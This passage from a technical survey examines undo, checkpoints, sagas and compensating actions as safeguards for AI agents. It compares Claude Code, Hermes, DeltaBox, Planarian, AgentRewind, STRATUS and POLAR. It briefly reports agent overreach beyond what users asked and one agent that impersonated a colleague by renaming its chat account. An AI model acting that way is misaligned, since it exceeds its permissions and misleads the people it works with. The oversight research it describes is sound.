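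Even a correct comparison of costs wouldn't settle whether the agent may act. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat reversibility as a substitute for authorisation or for limits specific to a field, such as medicine or finance. For example, an agent that reads a colleague's private messages without permission has done something wrong even if it changes nothing and nobody suffers a measurable loss.

### Catastrophic losses

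An average is a poor guide when a single error could be ruinous. The model treats a thousand losses of one hour the same as a single loss of a thousand hours, but a small firm may survive only the thousand small losses. For very rare and very damaging errors, the result also depends on the probability of the error and the size of the loss, neither of which anybody knows well.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". It treats the severity of harm as a separate criterion. Keeping the two separate seems right, since a small chance that undo fails may be acceptable for a spreadsheet but not for the only copy of a customer database.

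Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, but at the example's values, asking for confirmation lets through eight errors in ten. Undo lets through only one in ten, which is still too many if each error would bankrupt the shop. The owner would do better to reduce L, for instance by capping what the agent can pay in a day. In this case, GoEx's damage confinement matters more than its undo.

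### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

So far the comparison has been between asking about everything and asking about nothing. A sensible system might rely on undo for most actions and ask only about the few dangerous ones. People might then read those prompts more carefully, which would raise d for those actions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates fatigue in a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of prompts and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer was reliable for 25 prompts, asking about all 125 actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while asking about 64% of the actions let through 42%. Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows what would happen if people behaved this way.

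The best test with people suggests the opposite. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or block each action. Another first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money: always allow, never allow or ask. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of the overreach that went through did so because people approved it when asked, not because a rule allowed it.

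This doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts. The two designs differed in more than the number of prompts, and people who had written rules may have assumed the rules had already filtered out bad requests. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even early in a session, but they refused it much less often after 50 or more prompts, so cutting hundreds of prompts to a handful could matter more than cutting 18 to 11.

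## Saving and restoring files, processes and the agent's memory

In the cost model, a user who notices an error in time can reverse it in ten minutes. Whether this assumption is realistic depends on what the software saved before the agent acted and what other people have changed since.

### Saved states and inverse commands

Software can provide undo by saving an earlier state and restoring it, or by recording a command that reverses each action. Suppose an agent changes a spreadsheet cell from 200 to 250 and then to 300. With the first method, the program copies the whole spreadsheet before the changes and restores the copy to undo them. With the second, it saves the command "set the cell to 200" for the first change and "set the cell to 250" for the second. To undo both changes, it has to run the most recent command first, because otherwise the cell would end up at 250 instead of 200.

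Saving states works for any change, even one the program wasn't written to handle, but it can take a lot of space, and restoring a copy overwrites everything the copy covers. Inverse commands affect only what the agent changed. However, a developer has to write one for each kind of action, and many actions destroy the information the inverse needs. A program can restore a deleted row only if it saved the row first, so inverse commands usually need some saved data too.

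*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with a record for undoing database commands. The system takes snapshots of the files and running programs on the agent's own machine. It can't do this for a remote database that belongs to somebody else, so for each command the agent sends there, it copies the rows that the command will change, runs the command, and records which rows the command affected. The database completes all three steps or none of them. To roll back, Planarian works backwards through its record, puts back the rows that the agent changed or deleted, and removes the ones it added. Then it restores the local files. The prototype refuses any database command that it can't reverse.

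Restoring only one side can leave the two in conflict. For example, Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up a database and writes a report of its changes. If the user restores the report but not the database, the report no longer describes what the database contains. In their tests on system and database administration, managing both sides added only 1–3% to task time.

### Copying a file before each edit

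Claude Code saves a copy of a file just before one of its editing tools changes it, and treats each user prompt as a checkpoint. When the user rewinds to a checkpoint, Claude Code restores the old contents of the files it changed and deletes the files it created. This uses few resources because the program copies only the files it edits. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes a session's copies about 30 days after saving the last one.

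The biggest gap is that Claude Code doesn't track changes made by shell commands, which are text commands to the operating system that can move files, delete them or run a script. Anthropic's developer documentation still listed this gap as of November 2026, with one exception. Rewinding can undo a shell command's changes to a file if an editing tool also modified that file in the main conversation, because Claude Code then has a copy.

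Suppose the shop owner's agent corrects a file of notes with its editing tool and then runs a downloaded script that rewrites the spreadsheet. Rewinding restores the notes but not the spreadsheet, and the owner could easily think that everything is back as it was. If the agent had used only shell commands, the menu wouldn't have offered to restore files at all, so the owner would at least have seen that rewinding couldn't restore them.

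Rewinding also does not undo most edits by subagents, helper agents that take on part of a task. It skips files that the project accesses through certain kinds of link, but reports how many it skipped. Anthropic describes checkpoints as a way to recover quickly within a session and recommends Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project, for permanent history.

### A hidden Git repository

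An agent can also use Git itself to save checkpoints. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains how the company's Hermes Agent saves versions of a whole project in a hidden Git repository, separate from any the user keeps. Git stores identical contents only once, so unchanged files take up almost no extra space. Hermes saves a version before it uses its file tools or runs a shell command from a list of destructive ones, such as commands that delete, move or overwrite files. The user can compare any saved version with the current files and restore all of it or just one file.

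This covers more than Claude Code's copies, but the list can't anticipate every command, so a script that overwrites files may run without a new checkpoint. Hermes saves at most one version per folder in each turn, so a rollback can't separate two mistakes from the same turn. By default it leaves out files larger than 10 MB and keeps 20 checkpoints per project. It takes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container, a common kind of sandbox, so a user who adds a container for safety loses this form of undo.

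Checkpoints are off by default in Hermes because most users never roll back and the saved versions take up space. When they are on, the agent goes ahead even if a snapshot fails. That is reasonable if undo is an extra convenience, but not if it is meant to replace confirmation, because the agent would then be acting without either safeguard. Waghmare and Sufi tested a stricter rule, in which their software withheld the agent's edit if it couldn't save a copy of the file.

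### Copy-on-write file systems

A copy-on-write file system can save a whole folder without copying it. A snapshot keeps the existing data unchanged, and the system writes any later changes somewhere else. Taking a snapshot requires almost no time or space, and the space it needs grows only as the files change. To restore the earlier state, the system uses the original data instead of the later changes.

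*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves and restores files using layers. The agent sees the newest version of each file, whichever layer it is in. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it to hold later changes. To roll back, it switches to the layers that existed at the checkpoint and adds a new empty layer on top. The switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds, regardless of the checkpoint's age.

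Because every write goes through the file system, it also captures changes made by shell commands and scripts, the main gap in Claude Code's rewind. It covers only the files it manages, which in DeltaBox are those in the task's folder. If a script changes a settings file elsewhere on the machine, the rollback won't undo that change.

### Snapshots of running programs

Restoring files may not be enough if a program is still using them. Suppose the agent's script has loaded the spreadsheet into memory when the owner restores the old file. The script still holds the wrong figures and may write them back the next time it saves. Restoring only the program causes the opposite problem, because its memory then holds old contents that are no longer in the file.

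CRIU, a widely used Linux tool, pauses running programs and writes their memory, open files and other details to disk, and it can later rebuild the programs from that record. After the first save, it can record only the parts of memory that have changed. DeltaBox uses CRIU as a fallback but has a faster method for simple programs. At each checkpoint, it makes a frozen copy of the program, which shares the original's memory until either one changes it. To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches the file layers, and starts a new copy from the frozen one.

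The table gives Dong and colleagues' figures for several methods. The first three rows are typical ranges, and the others are averages from their tests on coding tasks.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the folder | Files | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Git working copy | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Btrfs or LVM (copy-on-write) | Files | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
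| CRIU plus file copies | Files and programs | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| E2B (virtual machine) | Files and programs | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Files and programs | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

The shop owner, who might undo something once a week, wouldn't notice the difference between the last two rows. The difference matters much more when an agent uses undo to search for a solution, trying one approach after another. In Dong and colleagues' tests, each search made about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks. Saving and restoring added at least 64% to the running time with E2B but 1–2% with DeltaBox, which did most of the saving while the agent was waiting for the model to reply. Without a limit on the frozen duplicates, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

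Checkpoints that take little time and storage may also benefit people who rarely undo anything. If the software can save one before every action, the user can return to the moment just before a mistake and lose less of the agent's correct work. However, restoring a checkpoint does not undo external effects.

### When somebody has worked on the file since

A perfect copy of the earlier state can still be the wrong thing to restore. Suppose the shop's accounts are in a text file with one entry per line. The software saves a copy, and the agent then changes a supplier's invoice from $1,240 to $2,140 by mistake. An hour later, the bookkeeper adds a cash sale of $85 at the bottom of the file. The owner then notices the wrong invoice and asks for an undo. There are at least three ways the software could respond:

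- **Whole-file restore** puts back the saved copy. The invoice is right again, but the cash sale has disappeared, and nobody may notice.
- **Restore only if unchanged** first checks whether the file is still exactly as the agent left it. It isn't, so the software does nothing. The sale is safe, and the owner has to correct the invoice by hand.
- **Three-way merge** compares the file before the agent's edit, after it, and now. It can tell that the agent changed the invoice and the bookkeeper added the sale, so it reverses the first change and keeps the second.

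If the bookkeeper had instead added "paid 3 May" to the line with the wrong invoice, restoring the whole file would delete the note, and the check for changes would again stop the undo. The merge would also stop because both edits affect the same line, and a person would have to decide which parts to keep.

Waghmare and Sufi tested these three policies on four small text files with different characters and line endings. They tried each policy on each file in four situations, for a total of 48 observations. In one situation, the software couldn't save a copy and didn't make the edit. The table shows the other three situations.

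| Later edit | Whole-file restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Undid the agent's edit (4 of 4) | Undid the agent's edit (4 of 4) | Undid the agent's edit (4 of 4) |
| In another paragraph | Erased the later edit (4 of 4) | Left the file alone (4 of 4) | Undid the agent's edit and kept the later one (4 of 4) |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit (4 of 4) | Left the file alone (4 of 4) | Left the file alone (4 of 4) |

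These results follow almost directly from how the policies work, and a test on four similar files can't establish how often such conflicts happen in practice. The experiment is more useful for showing how a test of undo can mislead. Whole-file restore recovered the original file perfectly every time, so a test that checked only for this would have passed it, even though it destroyed all eight later edits.

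Merging can also miss when one edit depends on another on a different line, which these tests didn't cover. Suppose the bookkeeper had typed a monthly total on a separate line, using the wrong invoice. The merge would correct the invoice but keep the total, which would then be $900 too high. A line-by-line merge also doesn't work on an ordinary Excel file, which isn't stored as lines of text.

Current products differ in how they restore files. Claude Code restores whole files, and its documentation mentions no exception for files that the user has edited since. By default, Hermes restores a file only if it still matches what the agent's file tools last wrote, and it lists the files it skipped. The user can override this and restore everything. But Hermes doesn't record what shell commands write, so under the documented rule it may treat a file that the agent changed with a shell command as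 the user's work and skip it.

Hermes also saves the current files before each rollback, so the user can reverse it. This seems well worth copying. A rollback can still erase later work, but the work can be recovered if somebody notices it is missing.

### Later work in Git and databases

Commands that reverse an earlier action have the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo for Git and for SQLite, a common database program, in 16 scenarios with two variants each. In one, an agent saved a change to a shared Git branch and a colleague then saved another. The usual undo command moves the branch back by one change, so it removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. A simple check that the agent's change was still the latest prevented the error.

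In SQLite, the agent created a table and a person later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action meant deleting the table, which also deleted the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, even though the person's work was gone.

Inverse commands worked better when they included a check. When the agent changed a value, the software saved the old one and restored it only if the row still held what the agent had written. This preserved later edits, whether to the same row or to another. For data that several people share, this is better than restoring a snapshot of the whole database, which would erase everyone's later work. Planarian's inverse commands also restore individual rows, but its guarantee of consistency assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses.

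Waghmare and Sufi made all the later changes before the undo began. A colleague who saves a change during a rollback might still lose it, unless the software locks the data between the check and the restoration.

An undo command may restore less than it seems to, even if no work has been done since the action it reverses. Git keeps a few marker files while a user is merging two branches. Undoing a commit during a merge restored the project's files but lost the markers, so Git no longer treated the merge as in progress.

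Sometimes recovery depends on software that neither the agent nor its user controls. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor with formatting. All three recovered the draft if the page itself had saved every change. An agent therefore can't safely assume that it can undo closing a tab. The researchers used different test methods for different browsers, so the comparison doesn't show that one browser is better.

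### What the agent should remember after a rollback

A model chooses its next action based on its context, the text it receives with each request, which includes the record of its earlier actions. After a rollback, that record may be wrong. If it still contains "March invoices corrected" but the files are back in their old state, the agent may skip the March invoices. If the software rewinds the context too, the record of the failed attempt is lost, and the agent may well try the same approach again.

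Claude Code lets the user rewind the files, the conversation or both. Hermes normally undoes the latest turn of the conversation along with the files. Planarian keeps the whole context and adds a notice of the rollback, describing the restored state and what earlier attempts did from there.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested an agent that can choose an earlier checkpoint when it is stuck and write a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and the context to that checkpoint and then adds the note. They used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement it hadn't met. A run ended when the work was complete or the agent had failed on the same requirement five times in a row.

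The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed the tasks with the full system, without any rewinding, and with one part of the system removed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context rewound, files not restored | 43.9% |
| Files restored, context not rewound | 65.9% |
| Both restored, no note | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rewinding. If an agent forgets its recent actions but their effects remain in its files, it will be wrong about the state of the project. It is also likely to fail again if it forgets why it failed. A product that offers rollback but mishandles the agent's memory could be worse than one without rollback.

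One task shows how the parts work together. The agent had to repair a software library and produce a catalogue of image files without altering six deliberately broken ones. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. Without rewinding, the agent made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. When it had to start over after each failure, it lost its good repairs every time and still hadn't succeeded after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before it made the catalogue, kept the repairs, and used its note to avoid the wrong setting.

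Zhuang and colleagues also tried having a small AI model review each action beforehand and block any it judged unsafe. With this check, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of the tasks, far fewer than with no safeguard. The reviewer was a weak model and the benchmark didn't measure any harm it prevented, so this isn't a fair test of confirmation in general. But the result does suggest that wrongly blocking actions can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes, whereas undo lets the agent carry on.

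The gain from rewinding may be smaller elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks created by others, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Their agent also received an automatic alert that its work was incomplete. The shop owner's agent would usually get no such alert, and it can't rewind from an error it hasn't detected.

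The note can also cause trouble if it contains claims that the rollback has made false. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent keep the goal of the task, what it has learned about its environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. It should leave out its current position in the task, which it can get from the restored checkpoint. For the shop, "this supplier bills in euros" should survive a rollback, but "I have corrected the March invoices" should not, except as a record of an earlier attempt. The agent should also note the conditions of a failure. If it couldn't import the bank statement because the file hadn't arrived, it shouldn't conclude that importing never works.

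Their system relies partly on the agent to notice that it is stuck. It also asks the same model, in a separate request, to review progress at intervals and decide whether to roll back. These reviews are more frequent when progress looks doubtful. If the model decides to roll back, it looks for the latest checkpoint that would remove the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible.

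On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with written lessons alone, and 76.8% with both. Yu and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, and their method had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, a method that kept lessons without restoring anything did slightly better. They didn't compare their system with AgentRewind, so it isn't clear how much their stricter rule for the note adds. But both papers found that restoring an earlier state without keeping a lesson gains little at best.

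Some agents keep a long-term memory across tasks, and mistakes can end up there too. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a version of the whole memory each time the agent writes to it, so that a user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier one. After a rollback, the agent scored about 10 percentage points higher at answering questions and writing summaries consistent with the restored memory than it did with the best method that didn't restore the whole memory. A full rollback suits a user who wants the agent to forget something false, but an agent retrying a task needs to keep what it has learned, so the software has to treat the two cases differently.

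*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists other places where traces of an abandoned attempt can remain, including the saved session transcript and temporary data on the server that runs the model. It cites tests in which such leftover data changed an agent's later decisions even though the abandoned text was no longer in the agent's context.

The agent must remember any effect that the rollback didn't undo. AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder, so it doesn't undo payments or sent emails. If the context goes back to a point before the agent paid a supplier, and the note doesn't mention the payment, the agent may pay again.

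## Reversing changes across several services with compensating actions

AgentRewind can't undo a payment because the payment happens on another company's computers. Much of the shop's monthly close has the same problem. Different companies may run the customer database, the accounting program, the payment service and the email service, and none of them is likely to let the shop copy its whole system and later restore it. If one did, restoring the copy would also erase whatever its other customers had done since the copy was made.

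Copies of separate services could also conflict, as the report and the database do in Guo and colleagues' example, unless the shop made all the copies at the same moment.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question over the company chat. Instead, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would not have changed the account's name back, because the chat was a separate system.

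Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs, and it classified only 35 as cases where restoring the agent's own state would have been enough. Most of the 95 runs were question-answering tasks, and restoring state was usually not enough because the agent would have followed the same bad plan or policy again. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often agents need to reverse changes on other services.

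### Why a long task can't be a single transaction

Within one database, a transaction prevents half-finished work by grouping changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. Suppose the shop moves $100 between two accounts and the computer crashes after subtracting the money from the first. When the database restarts, it puts the $100 back. The database usually locks the data a transaction uses until the transaction ends, to keep other programs away from unfinished changes.

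This works well for a transaction that takes milliseconds. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, considered transactions that last hours or days because they use a lot of data or wait for a person to type something. Until such a transaction finishes, everybody else who needs the data it has locked has to wait. Long transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for data that the other has locked, and the database has to cancel one of them. In an analysis they cite, deadlock frequency rises with the fourth power of the number of items a transaction uses, so doubling the items means 16 times as many deadlocks. A long transaction is also more likely to be running when the system crashes.

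Garcia-Molina and Salem argued that replacing locks with another mechanism wouldn't solve this. As long as the whole task has to be all-or-nothing, anyone who needs the same data can't finish before it does.

An agent's task is long in this way because the agent waits for the model between steps and may wait all night for its user. It also involves several companies, while an ordinary transaction covers one database. Two-phase commit can extend a transaction across several systems. Each system first guarantees that it can make its change, and then they all make their changes together. But every system has to take part, and *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) notes that the method needs more coordination and can leave systems blocked while the outcome is uncertain.

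### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed giving up all-or-nothing for the task as a whole. A saga is a long task split into short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which releases its locks as soon as it finishes. Each also has a compensating transaction, C1, C2 and so on, to reverse it if a later step fails. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

- If every step succeeds: T1, T2, …, Tn
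- If the saga stops after step j: T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

The last step needs no compensation, because the saga is complete once it succeeds.

A compensating action reverses the effect of a step, which may differ from restoring the old data. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight. Suppose 40 seats were already taken, so the step raises the count to 41, and another customer's booking then raises it to 42. Restoring the old value of 40 would lose the other customer's reservation. The compensating action should instead subtract one, which leaves 41.

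The basic algorithm is:

1. Record the start of the saga in a log.
2. Run the next step. When it finishes, record its compensation in the log, with any details the compensation will need.
3. If every step finishes, record the end of the saga.
4. If a step fails, cancel that step with the database's ordinary transaction mechanism. Then run the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the latest, and log each one.
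5. After a crash, look for sagas that have a start in the log but no end. For each, find the last completed step without a finished compensation, and work backwards from there.

When the steps run on outside services, a crash may leave it unclear whether the last step took effect. This difficulty is closely related to the output commit problem.

Suppose the shop owner asks the agent to turn a retail customer into a trade customer. This takes four steps on four services.

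| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the customer's status to "trade" | Change it back to "retail" |
| 2 | Add $50 of store credit as a welcome gift | Take $50 off the credit balance |
| 3 | Book a weekly delivery, which only trade customers can have | Cancel the weekly delivery |
| 4 | Issue a new invoice at trade prices | None needed |

The first three steps succeed, but the accounting program rejects the invoice because the owner has already closed the month. The software then cancels the delivery, takes back the credit and changes the status to "retail". It cancels the delivery before changing the status because the delivery service might not let a retail customer manage a trade delivery, even to cancel it.

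Garcia-Molina and Salem also allow forward recovery, in which the system returns to a saved point and tries the remaining steps again. If the accounting program had been offline for only a minute, retrying would make more sense than canceling the delivery and taking back the gift. A saga needs no compensations if its steps always succeed eventually, as in their example of a bank calculating interest on each of its accounts.

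### When a compensation fails

Suppose the customer spent $30 of the gift before the invoice failed. The credit balance is $20, and the service doesn't allow a negative balance, so the second compensation fails. Retrying produces the same error. The weekly delivery is gone, but the customer still has the trade status and the rest of the credit.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest two ways to handle this. A programmer can supply a second version of the compensation that achieves the same result another way. Here, it might take the remaining $20 and bill the customer for the other $30. Or the software can stop and ask a person to correct the problem, then continue with the remaining compensations. They admit that relying on a person isn't elegant but call it practical, because the saga holds no locks and other work can continue while it waits.

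The owner might reasonably decide to let the customer keep the $30, since an agent that keeps trying to recover it could easily annoy a good customer over a small sum. The owner can only make that business decision if the software reports exactly which steps it has reversed and which it hasn't.

Even when every compensation succeeds, other people may have acted on the unfinished saga. A colleague could have exported a list of trade customers while this one was on it, and changing the status back won't correct the exported list. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept this so that the system can release locks early, and reversing one step doesn't require it to reverse other work that used that step's results. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents run at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with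 the others.

### What a compensation leaves behind

Even a full refund doesn't restore the earlier state. The payment company may keep a fee, and the customer has noticed that the shop made a mistake. If the customer's account was nearly empty, the charge may also have caused another payment to fail.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, try to put these differences into numbers. Their software checks an agent's action before it runs and scores how well it could be reversed:

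- An exact inverse scores w, a number up to 1 that expresses how confident the person who described the action is in that description.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and zero otherwise.
- A compensation with a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores w × (1 − loss).
- An irreversible action, or one with an external side effect, scores zero.

The software blocks any action that scores below 0.80. With w at 0.95, a refund with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and is blocked. A sequence of actions gets the score of its worst step. This is a sensible way to catch a single irreversible step, but it ignores how small losses add up, so fifty refunds with a small fee each score the same as one.

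Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The check improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the six models with airline tasks, but on retail tasks, the two models that did best without it each lost more than 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures whether the agent did its task, not how much harm the check prevented. A customer may well want something that is hard to reverse, and blocking it makes the agent less useful.

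### Keeping track of what has already happened

Rollback seems to be rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It describes the collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census. Many of the works concern an agent's memory, so the survey doesn't show how many commercial agents can cancel a booking or refund a payment.

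Chang and Geng's SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of cooperating agents. It keeps three kinds of record outside the models' contexts: the task data, a log of actions with the reasons and compensating actions for each, and a graph of the dependencies between actions. Separate agents with short contexts check the others' work, because a model that has been working for a long time may overlook earlier instructions.

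Their design example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. The software books a flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If a booking fails, the software uses the dependency graph to decide which earlier bookings to cancel, then replans the affected part of the trip. Each cancellation follows the company's policy and may incur a fee.

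Chang and Geng tested four planning problems rather than these bookings, and two of the problems introduced a disruption partway through. In one, a driver was collecting two wedding guests from the airport when a nearby accident tripled travel times to and from it. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver set out for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. In the other, a delayed flight disrupted a family dinner, and Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended despite an instruction that somebody stay at home.

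SagaLLM avoids the first kind of error by treating logged actions as fixed, so a new plan must start from what actually happened. This also helps with compensation, since an agent can't cancel a booking it has forgotten. But Chang and Geng compare the plans in prose and give no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, yet they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. Because the problems involved only schedules, the tests don't show whether SagaLLM's compensating actions would work on real services.

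Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations. By their figures, it raised the average task score in seven of the 18 combinations and lowered it in 11. They caution that it was not a faithful copy of SagaLLM, so this is weak evidence against the original, but it suggests that adding compensations to an agent won't automatically improve its performance.

### Undoing repairs that make things worse

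A saga runs its compensating actions when a step fails or someone aborts the saga, but an agent's command can run without error and still do damage. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a system that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it, and both can only read the system's state. A third agent attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse.

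STRATUS gives every state of the cloud service a severity:

severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service agreements + w3 × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity. A repair can contain up to 20 commands. STRATUS keeps the repair if the severity afterwards is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes all of it. For example, STRATUS keeps a repair that raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9. If another repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, STRATUS undoes it, which returns the severity to 15.

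If undo always works, a problem can never be more severe at the end of a repair than it was at the start. It may still get worse during the repair, which would affect the cloud service's users. The guarantee also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, and it doesn't cover changes an engineer makes by hand during the repair.

STRATUS saves the state of each resource before changing it and puts the record on top of a stack. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure, taking records off the top so that it reverses the latest change first. STRATUS rejects actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

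This approach restores an earlier state instead of compensating for the change. It is practical because cloud platforms such as Kubernetes let software declare a desired state and then bring the system into it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is harder for interactions with outside systems. The shop's payment service, for example, has no command to return to a state in which it never charged the customer.

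STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved 69.2% of 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud faults, while the best other agent solved 46.2%. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to test the effect of undo.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retry without undoing the last attempt | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
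| Undo the last attempt, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying barely helped unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed attempt. This is the best evidence among these systems that undo helps an agent finish its work, but it comes from only 13 problems, and a current model might need fewer retries than GPT-4o.

On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. But in eight cases, STRATUS relied on restarting the affected part of the system, which made the artificial faults disappear. Chen and colleagues concede that this may not work with real faults. Other cloud-repair agents are already in production use, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that every report on their performance comes from the company that built them.

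The severity rule would be harder to apply in the shop. A cloud service has alarms for many kinds of fault, but no alarm sounds when an agent gives the wrong customer a discount. The owner could count accounts that don't balance, but an agent can make the accounts balance and still leave the wrong name on an invoice.

### Combining local snapshots with remote compensations

Guo and colleagues' Planarian combines local snapshots with a record for undoing database commands. It keeps the two consistent by taking each checkpoint between tool calls. It waits for current requests to finish, blocks new ones, freezes the agent's programs, saves them with their files, and saves the current position in the list of database requests. During a rollback, it stops the programs first and restarts them only when both the database and the files are back in their earlier state.

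Guo and colleagues call the reversing commands compensating actions, but putting old rows back is more like restoring data than issuing a refund. The prototype can do this only for databases that use SQL, a standard command language. Someone would have to write new rules for an email or payment service.

A test of the combined system replayed a model's recorded requests from 50 database tasks. Planarian saved a checkpoint after every request and then rolled back both the database and the local machine. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but the whole task took only 3% longer because most of the time was spent waiting for the model. In tests without a remote database, system administration tasks took 1% longer with Planarian, compared with 20% longer with a method that copied everything at each checkpoint.

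These replays show that coordinated rollback can be fast, but they don't measure how often it would help an agent recover from a mistake in ordinary use. The paper's most striking result is a 15-fold improvement in the score of an agent that could return to earlier points in a Mario game.

Planarian also lets an agent try several approaches in parallel from the same checkpoint, each with its own copy of the local machine. But if a remote database supports only compensation, the parallel attempts can't use that database because they would interfere with one another. Some databases can create separate branches of their data, which would remove this restriction.

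### Who writes the compensations

Garcia-Molina and Salem expected programmers to write each compensation and acknowledged that some would be difficult. POLAR also relies on people to describe how to reverse each action. STRATUS and Planarian save work by generating the reversal from saved data under fixed rules, but this only works where the old data can simply be restored. Other systems, such as Atomix and Cordon, reduce the need for compensations by delaying effects until a check passes.

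A model could write compensating actions for services where nobody has defined them in advance. GoEx has a model do this when its table contains no reverse request. Kang and colleagues say that a model also writes SagaLLM's compensations, although SagaLLM's travel example simply pairs each kind of booking with a cancellation.

A wrong compensation can look right. Suppose the new trade customer had no store credit before the $50 gift, and a model writes "set the balance to zero" as the compensation. This works in a quick test, but if the customer returns a lamp for $40 of credit before the saga fails, the compensation wipes out that $40 too. "Take $50 off the balance" would have been correct. A model could also repeat the misunderstanding behind the original error. If the agent upgraded the wrong one of two customers with the same name, it might write a compensation that changes the other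 customer's record, leaving two errors to fix.

None of the papers on SagaLLM, STRATUS, Planarian and POLAR reports how often model-written compensating actions are correct. POLAR ignores model-drafted reversal rules until they are promoted to trusted status, which seems wise when the action involves somebody else's money or records.

When the compensation is written also matters. In the original saga, the system records a step's compensation as the step finishes, so the compensation has to exist before anyone knows whether they will need it. An agent could follow a stricter rule and submit the compensation before it acts. A person or a test could then check it against cases like the returned lamp, and the software could refuse the action if the compensation was missing or unacceptable. If the model writes the compensation only after something has gone wrong, the records may already be in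 a state that nobody planned for.

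## Holding effects back until a check is passed

A staged commit holds an action's effects back until a check is passed, like an email kept in the drafts folder. Nobody has to write a compensating action for effects that haven't happened, so a staged commit can cover actions that nobody could undo afterwards, such as sending an email or transferring money.

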